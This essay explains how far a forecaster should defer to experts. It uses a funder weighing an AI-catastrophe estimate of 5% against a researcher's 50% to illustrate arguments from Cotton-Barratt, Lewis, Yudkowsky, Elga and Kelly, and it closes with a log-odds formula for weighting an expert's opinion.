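# How much to defer to experts when forecasting and setting priorities

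## What deferring means

Epistemic deference is adopting someone's view, wholly or partly, because one thinks they are more likely to be right. Nearly everyone defers to doctors, mechanics and weather forecasters, and this usually goes well. Deferring is harder when forecasting unprecedented events or deciding which of the world's problems deserve money, because experts often disagree on those questions and outsiders can't easily check who is right.

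Suppose a funder who has read a fair amount about artificial intelligence puts the chance of an AI catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future) this century at 5%. She meets a researcher she respects, who has worked on the subject for fifteen years. He puts the chance at 50% but gives her no new argument. She could keep her 5%, switch to 50% or settle somewhere between, and several million dollars may depend on her choice.

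### Two reasons for going along with someone

In *Deferring* (2022), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two kinds of deferring. In epistemic deferring, a person gives someone else's view more weight than their own because the other is in a position to know better, as when a visitor asks a friend who knows the town where to get coffee. In deferring to authority, a person goes along because of a social contract, as when an employee puts up a fire alarm because the boss or the law requires it, even if the employee is certain that the alarm is pointless.

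Suppose the funder tells her staff to assume a 10% chance of AI catastrophe in every grant evaluation, so that she can compare grants. Staff who comply are deferring to authority, even if they don't believe the figure. Cotton-Barratt thinks large projects need this kind of deferring. For example, the programmers on a big piece of software will never all agree about its design, so somebody has to be able to decide.

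Deferring becomes a problem when an operating assumption turns into a belief. After two years of typing 10% into spreadsheets, a staff member may come to believe that the risk really is 10%. Cotton-Barratt describes how easily this happens. A boss often does know more than the staff, so obeying and believing feel much the same. A junior person may also adopt a senior person's opinion to be accepted, while telling himself that senior people tend to be right. Senior people can encourage this unintentionally, because they like it when others reach the same conclusions independently, which gives juniors a reason to present a borrowed view as their own. Cotton-Barratt suggests telling the boss something like, "I'm doing X because you asked, but Y looks better to me."

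He also thinks the effective altruism movement, a network of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, gets this wrong. In his view, its members dislike giving orders, so they coordinate groups by pressuring people to share beliefs, which works less well and does more harm to people's thinking. He bases this on his observations as an insider and gives no data, but the mechanism is plausible.

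The researcher has no authority over the funder, so her problem is purely epistemic. Cotton-Barratt argues for epistemic deferring when accuracy matters more than anything else and one is willing to make the effort to find out what the better-placed person thinks. Often both conditions hold only in part, and then it makes sense to defer partially. In his example, someone is choosing between two jobs, and nearly all her friends favour the one she likes less. Their opinion might change her decision if her preference is slight, but not if it is clear.

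Hardly anyone denies that expert testimony deserves significant weight, as Worsnip explains in the encyclopedia entry *Deference to Experts*. The controversial "strong view", which Michael Huemer, Linda Zagzebski and Thomas Grundmann have defended in various forms, is that a layperson should set their own judgement aside entirely and believe what the experts say. The argument for it is that laypeople assess evidence less reliably than experts and also overrate their own assessments. Someone who tries to give their own view a little weight will probably give it too much, so giving it none is safer. Jennifer Lackey objects that experts sometimes say obviously absurd things, and a layperson can notice this only if they are still using their own judgement.

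Worsnip finds Lackey's objection stronger against deferring to a single expert than against deferring to a near-consensus, and the funder has met only one expert, in a field where others put the risk far below 5%. Huemer advises laypeople to suspend judgement when experts disagree widely. That works for someone with no decision to make, but the funder has a budget, and even leaving it unspent would mean acting on some view of the risk.

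Deferring to one person is also different from epistemic modesty, the view that people should usually give more weight to the opinion of relevant experts or peers than to their own impression. A modest funder would consult many researchers and take something like an average, while a deferential one might adopt the 50% estimate of the researcher she met, even though most of his field disagrees. The short note *Epistemic deference* points out that a deferential person can be quite immodest, and compares deferring to picking the winner of a sports competition instead of competing.

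### Impressions and beliefs

If the funder defers to the researcher at all, she ends up with two probabilities. Her *independent impression* is the probability she reaches from evidence and arguments she has assessed, before counting what others believe. It is still 5%, because the researcher gave her nothing to assess. If he had shown her an argument she found convincing, it would have changed. Her *all-things-considered belief* is the probability she holds after also counting what others believe, and it may now be higher.

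In a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, Rolf Nelson complained that there was not yet an accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in everyone else's. Hal Finney (2008) took up the complaint in *Naming Beliefs* and asked readers for suggestions. His example is the old experiment of guessing how many beans are in a jar. When people call out their guesses in turn, later guesses lean towards earlier ones, and the answers are less accurate than when everyone writes a number down privately.

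*Independent impression*, a reference entry on the EA Forum discussion site, gives the rest of the history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed the term "independent impression", and the economist Robin Hanson suggested "first impression" among others, but none came into general use. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk urged readers of the blog LessWrong to state their "individual impressions" separately from their beliefs. The idea was then little used until about 2017, when Katja Grace revived it. Around the same time, in an essay defending modesty, Gregory Lewis independently drew an equivalent distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered", where a credence is a degree of belief.

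The all-things-considered belief is normally the one to act on, since it draws on more information. The impression is usually more helpful to share, because other people can combine it with the views they have already heard without counting the same opinion twice.

Hanson raised a difficulty with the 2009 proposal that nobody has fully resolved. Salamon and Rayhawk had defined an impression as resting only on evidence one has verified oneself, but it is unclear whether that includes a fact that one person recently looked up in an encyclopedia, or one that another vaguely remembers looking up years ago. Read strictly, the definition leaves hardly anyone with an impression about anything, including the funder, who has never trained a neural network. A more workable test is whether she is counting someone else's verdict on *the very question she is asking*. Her impression stays her own if she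 reads the results of an experiment and judges for herself what they imply about catastrophe, but not if she enters the researcher's 50% as a data point. Some cases fall in the middle, such as when she borrows a specialist's date for human-level AI and does the rest of the reasoning herself. The best she can do then is say which part is borrowed.

The same test shows why "inside view" and "outside view" are poor substitutes for these terms, though people often use them that way. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors used them to name two methods of estimating. An inside view works from the details of the case. An outside view starts from a base rate, which is how often similar cases turned out a certain way. Suppose the funder looks up how many inventions of the past two centuries have killed a tenth of humanity, finds none, and lowers her estimate. She has taken an outside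 view, but the assessment is still her own because she chose the comparison and did not use anyone else's opinion about AI. The researcher's 50% may come from a detailed account of how training an AI system goes wrong. If the funder adopts that figure, she is deferring to another person's inside view.

People who confuse the two distinctions can believe they have taken expert opinion into account when they have only used a base rate they chose themselves. That choice matters a lot, because comparing AI with earlier inventions suggests a low risk, while comparing it with what happened to other species when humans arrived suggests a much higher one.

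### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave both kinds of estimate in a recorded question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He said he thought the existential risk from AI was more than 50%, but that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He added that a figure taking into account the opinions of everyone he knows would be roughly 10% to 20%. The first figure is his independent impression, and the second is his all-things-considered belief.

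Sources have since quoted the two figures separately. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book warning of AI extinction, quotes "more than 50 percent" as Hinton's personal estimate and omits the lower figure. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, an article about a television interview, quotes him at "sort of 10% to 20%". Both quotes are accurate, but a funder who saw only one would badly misjudge either what Hinton makes of the evidence or what he believes after taking his colleagues' views into account. He did not explain how he got from one figure to the other, and both are rough.

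Experts' figures can also differ because they are estimates of different things. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes two estimates that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in 2023. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. Someone who asked him for his probability of "catastrophe" could have heard either number. The funder should find out which outcome an expert's 50% refers to before she moves her own estimate towards it.

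### Probabilities, odds and scores

The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1−p). A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. *Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1−p))

On this scale 5% is −2.94, 50% is 0 and 95% is +2.94.

The log-odds scale is useful because the same evidence moves everyone the same distance on it. Suppose a laboratory result is twice as likely to turn up in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the result doubles the odds. Someone at 5% goes from 1:19 to 2:19, which is about 9.5%. Someone at 50% goes from 1:1 to 2:1, or about 67%. Each has moved by 0.69 in log-odds, although the first rose by about 4.5 percentage points and the second by about 17. A change of one percentage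 point is also larger in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 1% to 2% is a step of 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% is a step of 0.04.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 20% on fifty occasions and the event happens on ten of them, she is well calibrated at 20%. Calibration alone does not make her useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

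The *Brier score* catches the difference. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, averaged over many questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. A rival who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and is calibrated at both, gets 0.09. (Some tournaments add the squared error on "it will not happen" as well, which doubles every score.)

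None of this yet shows whether the funder or the researcher is closer to the truth, because the century is not over, and if the worst happens, nobody will be left to check.

### Whom people defer to

A *superforecaster* is a person with a top record in scored forecasting tournaments, usually on short-run questions. The word comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project, which gave the title to about the top 2% of its forecasters. A *domain expert* is a person with specialist knowledge of a subject, whether or not anyone has scored their forecasts.

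These two groups roughly fit two conceptions of expertise that Worsnip contrasts. On the status conception, an expert is anyone the public treats as an authority on a subject. Such people are easy to find, but they may be biased or mistaken. On the reliability conception, an expert is someone with a record of being right. It makes sense to defer to such people, but outsiders can't check their record without some independent way of knowing the answers. Forecasting tournaments provide one by comparing forecasts with what later happens, which is practical for next year's election but not for the year 2100.

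A *prioritisation community* consists of researchers, funders and donors who compare problems to decide where resources do most good. Effective altruism is the main example. The simplest case of deference in it is donors following GiveWell, an organisation that looks for charities that do the most good per dollar and publishes a short list. A donor who sends $1,000 to a malaria charity on GiveWell's recommendation typically hasn't read the bed net trials or worked through the cost-effectiveness model. She wants a good answer, doesn't plan to master the subject, and can get GiveWell's conclusions for free. Cotton-Barratt thinks deferring is reasonable in such circumstances. He also worries less about a community that openly defers to a single source than about one whose members defer to each other, because with a single source everyone can see where the view came from.

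Even this donor may be deferring on values as well as facts without realising it. To rank charities, GiveWell has to decide how much preventing a child's death matters compared with raising a poor family's income, and field data cannot settle that. Worsnip points out that experts on the facts need not have special expertise on the related questions of value. If the donor adopts the whole ranking, she adopts GiveWell's value judgements too, but she could instead accept its estimate of deaths averted and apply her own weights.

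The funder has a harder problem than the donor, because randomised trials have tested bed nets and there is no comparable evidence about AI catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt recommends deferring in the early stages of learning any field that has something like agreed measures of progress. He excludes the choice between causes, such as malaria and AI, from this advice, and says he is more confused about what to recommend there.

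## Whether deferring should be the default

The funder could keep her own 5% estimate until someone gives her a reason to change it, or she could start from what informed people believe and depart from it only for a good reason. In autumn 2017 Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, argued that people should start from the informed view and rarely depart from it. That same autumn Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book opposing this kind of modesty.

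### One instrument among many

Lewis begins with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other everything they noticed about one tree but still disagree. Adam is 80% sure it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally good judges. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 60%. If they disagreed like this about ten thousand trees, he would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates than by siding with one of them every time.

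Adam knows everything that Oliver knows about the two judges, so Lewis thinks Adam should also say 60%. One of the two opinions is Adam's own, but that doesn't make it more accurate. Lewis argues that moving to 60% wouldn't throw away what Adam knows about the leaves, because his 80% already takes them into account. If Adam moved to 60% and then went back up a little because the leaves look so oak-like, he would be counting them twice.

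The benefit of averaging grows with the number of people. If their guesses scatter around the truth and their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. But people who distrust a field usually doubt that its experts' guesses centre on the truth.

Some people are also better judges than others. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns practically nothing more about the time from the sundial.

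Lewis wants people to adopt an *idealised* consensus, meaning the best estimate of what a perfectly informed and unbiased observer would believe. Counting heads won't always give this estimate. If better-informed people tend to give higher probabilities, one should extend the trend beyond the best-informed person available. If one group has a known bias, one should correct for it, and if the best-informed people disagree widely, one should be very unsure. Luise (2023), in *In defence of epistemic modesty [distillation]* summarises this as a working rule to believe what the experts agree on and be uncertain where they disagree.

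This means the funder's 5% and the researcher's 50% are each one piece of evidence, but the researcher's is more reliable.

One excuse Lewis expects people to give for not deferring is that they have a knock-down argument. A student who has taken an introductory economics course may think that supply and demand settle the case against a minimum wage. But in a poll, 38 prominent US economists split fairly evenly on whether a higher minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. All of them know the textbook argument, so they probably know something else that the student doesn't.

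Another excuse for not deferring is having evidence that the experts haven't seen. Lewis suggests predicting what they would believe after seeing it, and then showing it to them. If they hardly change their minds, the evidence was probably weaker than it looked. The funder could easily do this by showing her reasons for 5% to the researcher and a few of his colleagues.

People also dismiss experts as biased. Lewis asks these critics, "How are you better?" Bias justifies ignoring the experts only if it affects them more than it affects the critic, it outweighs their years of study, and no other group knows more than the critic. For example, someone who shows that academic philosophers are hopeless on consciousness may still have to defer to clever non-academics who have thought about it for a long time.

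If everyone in a community deferred, it would never discover anything. Lewis deals with this by separating impressions from beliefs. A scientist can spend years on an unpopular theory, argue for it in public, and still think it is probably wrong. Lewis admits that many people may find this psychologically impossible, and that good researchers may need to be overconfident.

### Disagreeing with an equal

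Philosophers have argued over Adam and Beatrice's situation for about two decades. They call two people *peers* on a question if both are equally likely to get it right. Adam Elga's *equal weight view*, from 2007, is that a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own.

Elga's main argument is that the alternative leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose two friends with equally good eyesight watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them may assume in each disagreement that she is probably right, then after a hundred disagreements she can conclude, without having checked a single result, that she has the better eyesight.

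Thomas Kelly thinks the equal weight view omits the evidence itself. Suppose the leaves support a probability of 40%, so Beatrice has read them properly and Adam has misread them. On the equal weight view, both should move to 60%. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, what they should believe depends on the leaves as well as on the two opinions, so Beatrice should stay closer to 40% and Adam should move most of the way towards her. Kelly also points out that if both had misread the leaves and said 80%, they should stay there on the equal weight view, however little the leaves supported it.

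That seems a fair criticism of equal weight as an account of who is being reasonable, but the criticism is hard to use as advice, because Adam also thinks he has read the leaves properly. The two views get closer as more people join the disagreement. Kelly accepts that the opinions of many independent peers can swamp the original evidence, so both philosophers would tell a lone dissenter facing a large and independent consensus to move a long way toward it. They differ most when only two people disagree, such as the funder and the researcher.

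The funder may also deny that the researcher is her peer or superior. Elga himself allows for this. In his example, two friends disagree about abortion and about many connected moral and factual questions. Neither has grounds, from her own point of view, for regarding the other as equally reliable on that whole group of questions, so the equal weight view doesn't require either to give the other's opinion as much weight as her own. The funder and the researcher may be in the same position if they disagree about how fast AI will improve, what training does to a system's goals and how governments will react.

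This is a large exception, and Lewis thinks it is dangerous to think less of someone because they disagree with you. Every mathematician disagrees with a crank who believes that there are no more real numbers than whole numbers. If he can count that against them, he will conclude that mathematicians are fools. The funder can reasonably guard against this by writing down whose judgement she respects on AI, and why, before she learns their probabilities.

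### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what a layperson should do with her own reasons when someone else clearly knows more. Linda Zagzebski defends a strong view of deference, in which an authority's belief *replaces* those reasons once the layperson has decided whom to trust. Jennifer Lackey holds that an expert is more like an adviser, whose opinion is strong evidence that the layperson adds to what she already has. On either view, the layperson should usually end up with nearly the same belief.

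Suppose a homeowner finds a crack in her wall. Subsidence causes half of all cracks of this type. A surveyor judges them correctly nine times out of ten. The homeowner, who has read up on the subject, is right six times out of ten, and her mistakes are independent of the surveyor's. The surveyor says the crack is harmless, but the homeowner thinks subsidence caused it.

If the surveyor's view replaces hers, the chance of subsidence is 10%. To see what happens if she adds his view to her own, imagine 1,000 such cracks:

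- Of the 500 that come from subsidence, the surveyor wrongly calls 50 harmless, and the homeowner correctly suspects 30 of those.
- Of the 500 that are harmless, the surveyor correctly says so for 450, and the homeowner wrongly suspects 180 of those.

The two of them therefore disagree in this way about 210 cracks, of which 30 come from subsidence. The chance is about 14%.

Whether the homeowner follows Lackey or Zagzebski can change what she does. Suppose that digging a test pit costs £1,000 and saves £8,000 if there is subsidence. Digging is worthwhile if the chance of subsidence is above 12.5%, so she digs only if she follows Lackey.

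Lackey's homeowner gets the better answer here, but only because she knows how unreliable she is. If she believes she is right eight times out of ten, the same calculation gives her 31%, and she would pay up to about £2,500 for a pit that is worth about £1,140 to her. Her estimate is then off by 17 percentage points, compared with 4 if she had ignored her own view. She would also go wrong if she had based her suspicion on the same features the surveyor looked at, because her mistakes would then not be independent of his.

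So adding evidence is right in principle, and replacement is a decent rule for people who can't tell how good their own judgment is. Replacement works badly if the expert is much less reliable than he seems. If the surveyor were right only six times out of ten, a homeowner who added his opinion to her own would end up at 50%, because the two would cancel out, while one who replaced her reasons with his would still be at 10%. The funder has no record of how often the researcher is right about catastrophes, so replacement would be risky for her.

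### Whether modesty defeats itself

Lewis concedes that only a minority of the experts on disagreement hold views like his. So if the funder adopts his policy and asks those experts about the policy itself, it seems she should give it up.

Lewis offers a few replies, which he describes as incomplete. One is that some philosophers may mean only that people are entitled to keep their views, not that doing so will make them more accurate. If so, the experts disagree less than they seem to about what makes people accurate. Lewis acknowledges that this reply is limited, because a modest person should presumably also be modest about whether accuracy is all that matters.

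Lewis also argues that milder views have the same problem. Someone who gives disagreement moderate weight learns that many philosophers give it less, so she lowers the weight and then has to reconsider the question using the new one. Only someone who ignores disagreement altogether clearly avoids this. But if that person believed the rubbish went out on Thursday and saw all the neighbours' bins out on Tuesday, she would have no reason to reconsider. Lewis therefore recommends being modest about everything except modesty, which he admits is inelegant.

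Elga defended a similar exception in 2010. He imagined a consumer magazine that rates both toasters and consumer magazines. If it tells readers to follow a rival that recommends a different toaster, its advice contradicts itself. Elga concluded that any basic method of forming beliefs has to rank itself above its rivals, so the exception isn't made only for modesty.

The objection mainly reduces confidence in the strong version, in which one's own view gets no extra weight. It does little to weaken the more modest idea of starting from the experts' view, because most philosophers who reject equal weight agree that disagreement should carry some weight and, as Worsnip noted, hardly anyone denies that expert testimony should too.

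### When experts have no reason to get it right

In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), Yudkowsky accepts that people should sometimes defer completely. He wouldn't trust his own judgement over the market price of Microsoft shares. Thousands of clever people work on such prices and quickly find out whether they were right. Anyone who spots an error can make a lot of money by trading on it, which also corrects the price. An amateur who thinks the price is wrong is therefore almost certainly mistaken.

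Yudkowsky argues that most institutions don't work like this. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating far too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. A friend asked how he could know that, given that Japan also had an ageing population, few women in work and heavily regulated markets. Yudkowsky had no expertise in monetary policy. He had read economists' blogs, decided that critics such as Scott Sumner were right, and saw no strong reason to expect the bank to get policy right. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else could print yen. An outsider who saw the mistake couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected the bad policy.

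In 2013 the bank got a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that the economy then grew by 2.3% in real terms, after a trend of falling output, and he treats this as confirmation.

In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) checked the official figures and found that real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett could see no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over. Inflation also stayed well below the Bank of Japan's 2% target for most of the following decade. Barnett concludes that these results don't support Yudkowsky's claim about them, though he doesn't think the bank was wrong to print more money.

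Sumner replied that "trillions of dollars" did seem excessive, but that share prices and unemployment suggested the policy had helped. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. That seems right, and the bank may well have been too cautious. But Yudkowsky presented Japan's growth as confirming his judgement, and anyone could have found from public statistics that it didn't clearly do so.

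Yudkowsky partly anticipates another weakness in the example, which is that it doesn't really separate his approach from Lewis's. While writing the chapter, he found that Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank, and that earlier Japanese governments had hinted that it should print more money. A modest person who consulted economists in general, and not just the bank's board, might therefore have ended up agreeing with Yudkowsky.

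Yudkowsky's other main example is his wife's severe winter depression, which the small lightboxes that doctors recommend hadn't helped. He found no studies of much brighter light, so he spent about $600 and hung up 130 LED bulbs, and she got much better. One patient doesn't prove much, and Yudkowsky says he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. But he didn't need to believe he knew better than the doctors to try it, because a modest chance of success was enough to justify a cheap and harmless experiment. Lewis would not object to that reasoning.

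### Two claims to test

In a discussion of his essay, Lewis reduced Yudkowsky's position to two claims. The first is that a fair number of expert groups are so badly placed to find the truth that a sensible outsider could do better. The second is that outsiders can reliably tell which groups these are. If both are true, people should bet against the experts in those cases. If either is false, they can still investigate their unorthodox ideas but should keep believing the experts in the meantime.

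There is decent evidence that some experts are badly placed. Yudkowsky's reasoning about incentives holds up even without the Japanese growth figures. In a comment on Yudkowsky's chapter, a reader quoted researchers at the FDA, the US drug regulator, who had written that failure to work out the best dose was a major reason for rejecting drugs. If companies with fortunes at stake neglect something that basic, it isn't surprising that nobody had studied 130 light bulbs.

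Lewis accepts some of this, but he distinguishes between experts being wrong and a question having no experts. Public health specialists know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine on its own, so an outsider can catch up with most of them on nicotine fairly quickly. It is harder to outdo people who have studied that exact question. Lewis adds that even biased experts tend to do better than chance. For example, a drug company wants favourable results whether or not its drug works, but it gets them more easily if the drug works.

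By Yudkowsky's standards, forecasting AI catastrophe looks much more like central banking than share trading, because nobody will soon find out who was right or get rich by correcting a bad estimate. The funder therefore has less reason to trust the experts' figures than she would in a field with quick feedback. But she lacks that feedback too, so its absence is no reason to trust her own 5% more than their figures. People can use Yudkowsky's argument about incentives to see where experts may be wrong, but they need some other reason to think they can do better.

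The claim that outsiders can *tell* is therefore the more doubtful one. Lewis compares people with a reputation for being right against the consensus to venture capitalists, because they win more often than chance but most of their bets still fail. If so, the right response to a good contrarian is to become somewhat less confident in the consensus, not to switch sides. Lewis admits that modest people would have been slow to recognise the horror of slavery, but he thinks they would also have resisted many waves of mistaken feeling, which he thinks have been more common. He bases both judgements on his general impressions rather than a count.

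Such a count would be hard to make fairly. Yudkowsky acknowledges that when a government tries something he favours, it will pick the most respectable of his ideas, so his policy successes are weak evidence about his stranger opinions. People who go looking for mistaken experts have a similar problem. Someone who examines fifty fields and picks the one where the experts look silliest is selecting for her own misunderstandings as well as for the experts' mistakes.

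Both sides cite the record of the rationalist community, a loose network of people around LessWrong who try to improve their reasoning with ideas from probability theory and psychology. Its defenders say the record is strong and counts against deferring by default. They point to the community's early concern about AI and its original work on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. They also argue that new ideas can take decades to spread through academic philosophy, so a lack of praise from professors is only weak evidence against the community's work.

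Lewis reads the same record as a warning. He credits the community with one big win, on AI, and little else. He says that specialists in the philosophy of religion, animal consciousness and quantum mechanics tend to find its answers rudimentary, even if they agree with them. On decision theory, he reports that the academics who knew the community's work were lukewarm at best. One of his critics, who like Lewis had not done a survey, replied that Lewis's account didn't match his own experience of talking to physicists.

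Carl Shulman, who commented on Lewis's draft, took a position in between. He thought Yudkowsky had some striking successes but was too quick to assume that institutions were dysfunctional, and should check more carefully whether they had good reasons for what they did. He did not object to disagreeing with specialists after such checking.

The success on AI looks more important now than it did in 2017 because the technology has advanced so quickly. It is good evidence that the community can spot a neglected topic, but much weaker evidence that its probability estimates are accurate. The funder could agree that AI deserved attention long before most academics gave it any and still not know whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

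### Who is doing the deferring

In 2018 Lewis debated these questions with Oliver Habryka, who ran the LessWrong website, at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Habryka agreed with much of Lewis's theory but thought that people who applied it naively would do badly.

They discussed a case modelled on the intelligence failure before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A friend spends a couple of hours searching the internet and announces that Iraq has no chemical weapons, although the CIA says it does. Lewis thinks a bystander should give the friend's opinion practically no weight, because thousands of people have views on this and some have studied it for years. He argues that if the bystander should ignore the two hours of searching, the friend should too.

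Habryka would have given the friend a 20% or 30% chance of being right. He contrasted the friend with an amateur who claims to have disproved the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Both men would dismiss the amateur at once, because mathematicians' methods have worked repeatedly. Habryka had never heard of a large class of experts who reliably got questions like the Iraqi one right, so he didn't think experts on such questions had earned the same deference.

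He also put a lot of weight on being able to see how someone reasons. He can question his friend, but he can't see how the analysts reached their conclusion. Lewis answered that a specialist on the Middle East would probably give a reasoned case too if asked, and that people shouldn't rate experts lower for reasoning they haven't looked at. The friend would have been right, since inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. But people remember this case because the experts were wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often such friends are right.

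By the end, Habryka and Lewis were closer than they had first seemed. Habryka argued that a few general habits, such as making quick numerical estimates, help with almost any question, and he cited superforecasters who had often beaten specialists. Lewis agreed that if superforecasters have the better record, a modest person should follow them over specialists. He also agreed with Habryka that a simple average of expert opinion is far from the best anyone can do, though he thought it would still beat most people's first impressions.

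They still disagreed about how many people have this kind of judgement, and whether one can recognise them without scored forecasts. Lewis asked how carefully Habryka had checked the track records of the people he trusted. Habryka replied that history shows some ways of reasoning to be far better than others. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that he can tell which of the people he knows reason well.

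Lewis also raised a serious difficulty for his own side, using the question of whether God exists. Theologians mostly say yes, and so do most people in the world. More intelligent people lean towards atheism, and so do philosophers, but philosophers of religion lean the other way, perhaps because religious people are more likely to choose that subject. Someone who wants to defer can therefore get almost any answer by choosing among these groups. Luise reports that Lewis's own attempt put the probability that God exists at about 10%. The funder will have the same trouble deciding whether the experts on AI catastrophe are the people who build AI systems, the people who study their dangers or the people who forecast well.

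Habryka's last worry was about learning. He argued that a mathematics student who accepts a strange axiom because everyone else does will probably not become a great mathematician, and that a student who thinks it can't possibly be true and spends a week trying to refute it has a better chance. He feared that Lewis would mistake the second student's attitude for arrogance. Lewis said he was happy with that attitude, provided that the student would give the mathematicians' answer if his life depended on being right. He complained that most people he met would give their own answer even then.

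If the funder's board meets tomorrow, she should probably answer as Lewis would. There is no consensus on AI catastrophe for her to adopt, so she would start from the whole range of informed estimates, give her own 5% a little weight among them, and remain very unsure. If she has a year, she can argue for her 5% as hard as she likes and try to find out why the researcher's figure is ten times higher, but she shouldn't base any large grants on her estimate in the meantime.

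## How much one expert's opinion should move a forecast

Suppose the funder has heard only from the researcher. Her own estimate is 5% and his is 50%, and she needs one number. She can treat the two estimates as imperfect measurements of the same quantity.

### A formula for the weight

The funder and the expert are both trying to estimate the probability that an ideal assessor would reach from all the evidence available today. In log-odds, each person's estimate is the ideal one plus an error. Assume that neither person tends to err in a particular direction. The typical size (standard deviation) of the funder's error is *s*, for self, and that of the expert's error is *e*. The correlation between the errors is *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

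If she puts weight w on his log-odds and 1 − w on her own, the average squared error of the mixture is

w²e² + (1 − w)²s² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s·e

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes this error smallest:

w = (s² − r·s·e) / (s² + e² − 2·r·s·e)

Suppose she thinks s is 1.5 and e is 1. An error of 1.5 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by about 4.5. If the ideal figure were 20%, her estimate would fall between 5% and 53% about two times in three, and his would fall between 8% and 40% about as often.

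If their errors are uncorrelated, his forecast gets a weight of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, and hers gets 0.31. His 50% is 0 in log-odds and her 5% is −2.94, so the weighted average is 0.31 × −2.94 = −0.91, or about 29%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, his weight rises to 1.5/1.75, or 0.86, and the combined forecast is about 40%.

She should listen to him more when they share more of their mistakes, because her own opinion helps only by cancelling some of his errors, and it can't cancel the ones she also makes. If their errors are unrelated, the mixture has a typical error of 0.83, compared with 1 for his figure alone. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, the mixture's typical error is 0.98, so her own view hardly helps.

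Her opinion should get no weight once r reaches e/s, which is 0.67 here, because it is then in effect a copy of his with extra mistakes. This could happen if she learned the subject from his lectures and misremembered some of them.

When r is above 0.67, the formula gives him a weight of more than 1. At r = 0.8, she would go past his 50%, to 67%. This makes some sense, because if they make the same mistakes and hers are bigger, her being so far below him suggests that he is too low as well. But she won't know r precisely enough to rely on this, so she should stop at 50%.

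The formula also assumes that neither of them is biased. Suppose she believes that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers, and that such researchers therefore typically overestimate the odds of disaster by a factor of two. She should then halve his odds before weighting them, which turns his 50% into 33%. If their errors are unrelated, she ends up at 20% instead of 29%.

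### The inputs are also judgements

Nobody has measured s, e or r for these two people, so the funder has to estimate them. The weight depends only on r and the ratio of s to e, so she doesn't need the absolute sizes of the errors. The table shows how her 5% changes under different assumptions.

| Her typical error compared with his | His weight, r = 0 | Result | His weight, r = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
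| Twice as large | 0.80 | 36% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.69 | 29% | 0.86 | 40% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 19% | 0.50 | 19% |
| Two-thirds as large | 0.31 | 12% | 0.14 | 7% |
| Half as large | 0.20 | 9% | 0.00 | 5% |

So the formula can justify anything from ignoring him to adopting his view. It is still useful because it turns a vague feeling ("he knows more than I do") into a claim she can examine, namely that his typical error is two-thirds the size of hers. It also stops her from claiming at the same time that he is a much better judge, that they have read the same papers, and that her estimate should stay near 5%.

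She may be tempted to choose the ratio that gives the answer she wants, so she should write it down with her other judgements before she hears his figure. How to estimate an expert's reliability is a separate subject.

The formula rarely gives an amateur's view a weight of exactly zero. Worsnip thinks people with no technical training are mistaken even to try to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet. If such a person's errors were five times as large as an expert's and uncorrelated with them, the formula would still give her view a weight of 0.04. But nobody can apply a weight that small reliably, so rounding it down to zero seems sensible.

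### When two opinions should add up

With the weight capped at 1, the mixture always lies between the two opinions. That makes sense if both people are judging the same evidence and each makes some mistakes, but it can be badly wrong if they have seen different evidence.

Suppose two analysts agree that a company has a 10% chance of going bankrupt this year. One then studies its accounts while the other interviews its customers. Without speaking to each other, both raise their estimates to 30%. Because each has found separate evidence of trouble, someone who had seen all of it would put the chance above 30%, even though any average of the two estimates is 30%.

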